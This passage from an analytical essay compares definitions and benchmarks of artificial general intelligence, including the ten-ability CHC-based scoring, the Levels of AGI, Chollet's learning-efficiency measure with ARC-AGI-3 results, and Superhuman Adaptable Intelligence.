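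Even with a good sample, the median can mislead. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and say that a machine above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. But few people would meet that standard themselves. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. The real share is higher because of the correlations behind the g factor. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be one in eleven.

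The standard rises again if we let people use tools and work together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Nick Bostrom, who treats matching an ordinary person and matching the whole of humanity as separate milestones. The two are very far apart. No Boeing engineer can design a 747 alone, so a machine that matched any one of them couldn't either.

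### Matching a profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Its test covers ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of mental tests. An evaluator gives the machine tasks for each ability, such as solving a maze, repeating a rhythm or recalling the plot of a film it saw last weekend. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

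| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project page had not added a newer model by August 2026. The scores are more useful for seeing how the method works than for judging current AI.

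The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for the first four abilities, or 90%, but only 21 of the 60 points for the rest, or 35%. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, the total would be zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a less drastic penalty for unevenness, which puts GPT-5 at 24% at most. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a machine with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

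Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that machines can hide a weakness by relying on a strength. For example, a language model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time. People do similar things. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits had an ordinary working memory, but he turned the digits into running times. It seems unfair to credit him and not the machine, unless the machine's method fails where his would not. Hendrycks and colleagues say the machine's method does fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

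*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this approach highly for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with. However, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a degree. The tests include calculus and musical judgement, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of this "human level".

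Speed is one of their ten abilities, tested with tasks such as copying text and doing simple sums. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their own ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and propose measuring it in each faculty instead. This suits the human pattern better, because a single speed score would average people's quick recognition of faces with their slow multiplication.

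### Breadth and level of performance

An earlier DeepMind proposal, by Meredith Morris and colleagues in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), rates a system on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system has to handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance:

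- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults".
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

There is also a level zero for systems that don't use AI. On this scale AGI is a series of stages, starting with "Emerging AGI", so nobody has to say exactly when it arrives. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo as an example of a narrow system at the Virtuoso level and notes that Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time as Emerging AGI.

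"Skilled adults" are a different group for each task. For English writing, Morris and colleagues compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore translate as well as a typical translator and program as well as a typical programmer, which is more than almost any one person can do. By 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, had switched to using the same sample of people for every task, which makes the standard much lower on tasks that most people have no training in.

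The levels also allow very uneven performance, because a system needs to reach the given percentile only on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a machine at the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and useless at the other 40 would be a Virtuoso, while one at the 89th percentile on all 100 would only be Competent. Someone who wants an assistant for unpredictable work would probably prefer the Competent one. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for weaknesses in each faculty, although an average within a faculty can still hide a failure.

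### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence entirely in terms of learning. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, intelligence is a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and the measure has to account for "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after playing it ten times and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. But if the first player started with most of the strategy built in, the second could be the more intelligent.

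In simplified form, the score for a task is

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet measures difficulty, knowledge and experience by description length, so nobody can calculate his score exactly. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, but his covers only tasks within human experience. He acknowledges that people are general only "in a limited sense" on this scale, and treats generality as a matter of degree. The overall score is an average, and a system can learn some skills efficiently and others badly.

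Experience here means information received, not time spent thinking. By this measure, a player who needs one example and a month of thought is more efficient than one who needs ten examples and a minute of thought.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turned this definition into a series of tests. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try the controls, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The designers left out words and cultural symbols, so the games depend only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other.

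Members of the public who had never seen the games tried them first, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore describes the testers as a group and does not mean that a typical tester solved every game.

The test scores a machine on the number of actions it takes. Under the rules at release, the foundation divided the second-best human tester's number of actions on each level by the machine's and squared the result. A machine that needed twice as many actions as the tester got 25% for the level, and one that needed ten times as many got 1%. This baseline is demanding, since most of the testers would have scored below 100% themselves.

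The foundation's results for the best AI systems rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, original paper | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March release, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game, keeps a record and carries out its moves. The foundation uses its Standard harness for every company's models and treats that result as the fair comparison. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps from earlier in the game. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time.

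Burnell and colleagues point out that if a better harness makes a model more intelligent, a calculator should make a person more intelligent too. They still recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose its parts and users never use the model alone. If we credit a person with what she can do with a notebook, we should probably credit Astra with what it can do with its record-keeping. But then the 99.9% is a result for the model and harness together, and the testers should have had equally good notes.

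Even the 62.7% is hard to interpret as a level of ability. Under the March rules, Astra could have earned this score as a good all-round player that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. It could also have earned it with large gaps in its ability, by matching the baseline on a little under two thirds of the test and failing the rest.

A high score on the test is good evidence that a system can discover the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games without wasting many moves. Scores below 1% in March somewhat supported the view that AI could not do this, but by September that view was no longer tenable. The test does not measure whether a system can remember a skill for a month, learn from a conversation or control a body.

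The score also leaves out much of the denominator of Chollet's formula, because it counts actions within the game but not the training that came before. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could get the same score as one that had not, despite having far more experience. The human testers also had years of experience with objects, buttons and games. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

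### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet about measuring learning, but they reject the word "general" and using humans as the standard. This continues LeCun's side of the exchange with Hassabis. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead, which they define as "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and learning "tasks outside the human domain that have utility". They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They expect the best systems to be specialists, and think the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry, so uneven ability is not an objection to SAI.

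They use three tests to reject rival definitions. A definition must be feasible, which in their view rules out requiring a system to do well at everything computable. It must be consistent, so a definition based on human abilities can't be called general. It must also be assessable. They say OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", fails this test because the systems would need testing on an ever-growing list of jobs.

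SAI does not clearly pass the first test. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing can exceed perfect play, so no system can satisfy the definition as worded. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would fix this. The paper's abstract has a weaker version that covers only "anything important that we can do", which would exclude noughts and crosses but would still include some tasks on which people already get full marks.

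It passes the consistency test, but mainly because it doesn't use the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues' standard would also pass if they renamed it "human-level AI", which is how they describe it themselves.

Assessability is the test SAI has the most trouble meeting. The list of tasks humans can do is longer than the list of economically valuable tasks, and it grows just as fast. Goldfeder and colleagues respond to such worries by measuring how fast a system adapts instead of checking skills one by one, but an evaluator still has to choose which new skills to time and how to weigh them. They don't define "utility" or say whether speed is measured in hours or in number of examples, or how slowly a system could adapt and still qualify. They also object to human baselines, but nobody could tell whether a system exceeds people without one.

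SAI is still a useful research goal because it directs attention to learning and to problems people can't solve. But it has much the same gaps as the definitions it is supposed to replace.

### Can we rank intelligences on one line?

The totals and levels above assume that we can compare very different systems on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such comparison is arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. There is no natural list of goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. If one reasonable formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as reasonable will give it a very different score.

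They add that making people the standard is hard to justify. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", and people's plans fail almost everywhere in the universe, including the deep sea and the middle of the sky. They call AI a strange intelligence, with strengths and weaknesses in combinations we aren't used to. A vision program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score shows less about a machine than about a person, because researchers established how the test relates to other abilities by studying people.

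This is a convincing objection to precise scores, but some systems can still be ranked. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities and better on seven, so its overall score is higher with any set of positive weights. The ranking of GPT-5 against an educated adult does depend on the weights, because the adult is far better at storing memories and GPT-5 probably knows more facts.

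Some pairs fall between these cases, and nearly everyone would rank them the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". AI Impacts also uses a rough spectrum of performance, though it admits there is no good measure for comparing different kinds of mind. Such an ordering is enough to establish that AI has become more general since Deep Blue, but not to identify the day AI passes people, because at that point each will probably be ahead on different abilities.

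### What each definition assumes about the brain

The view that the brain is a general intelligence of uneven speed includes a proposal to define "human-level general intelligence" by the pattern of what people are fast and slow at. Taken literally, this would require a machine to be slow at multiplication. The definitions here avoid that by treating human ability as a minimum. A sensible version of the proposal would call a machine human-level if it can learn nearly every class of problem that a stated group of people can learn, at least as well as they do, with similar tools and no more examples or time. It could be far better than people at some classes, but that would not make up for a class it never learned.

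Hendrycks and colleagues must assume that their ten abilities cover what matters in human thought. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, like the g factor, misses abilities that everyone shares equally, so a machine could lack one without anybody noticing. The method also assumes that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. The method doesn't require the brain to be universal or close to ideal induction.

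Morris and colleagues assume the least about the brain in defining their levels of AGI. They judge capabilities rather than processes, so a brain made of a thousand modules would set the same standard as a brain with one learning mechanism. They do have to assume that the tasks people perform are varied enough for success at most of them to count as "general".

Chollet's definition needs much more, because measuring how efficiently people learn requires knowing what they start with. If much of human knowledge about objects and goals is innate, people are less efficient learners than they seem, since prior knowledge belongs in the denominator of the formula. If they acquire most of it in childhood, it still belongs there, but as experience. Players took eleven times as long to finish a video game without its visual cues, which shows how much this knowledge can contribute. ARC-AGI-3 removes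 only some of that contribution.

The definition of SAI depends on there being useful tasks outside the human domain. If people could learn anything computable given enough time and paper, no computable task would be outside that domain in principle, and the second half of the definition would cover only tasks at which people are impractically slow. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept that, since their measure is speed, but SAI would then be compatible with the human generality they deny.
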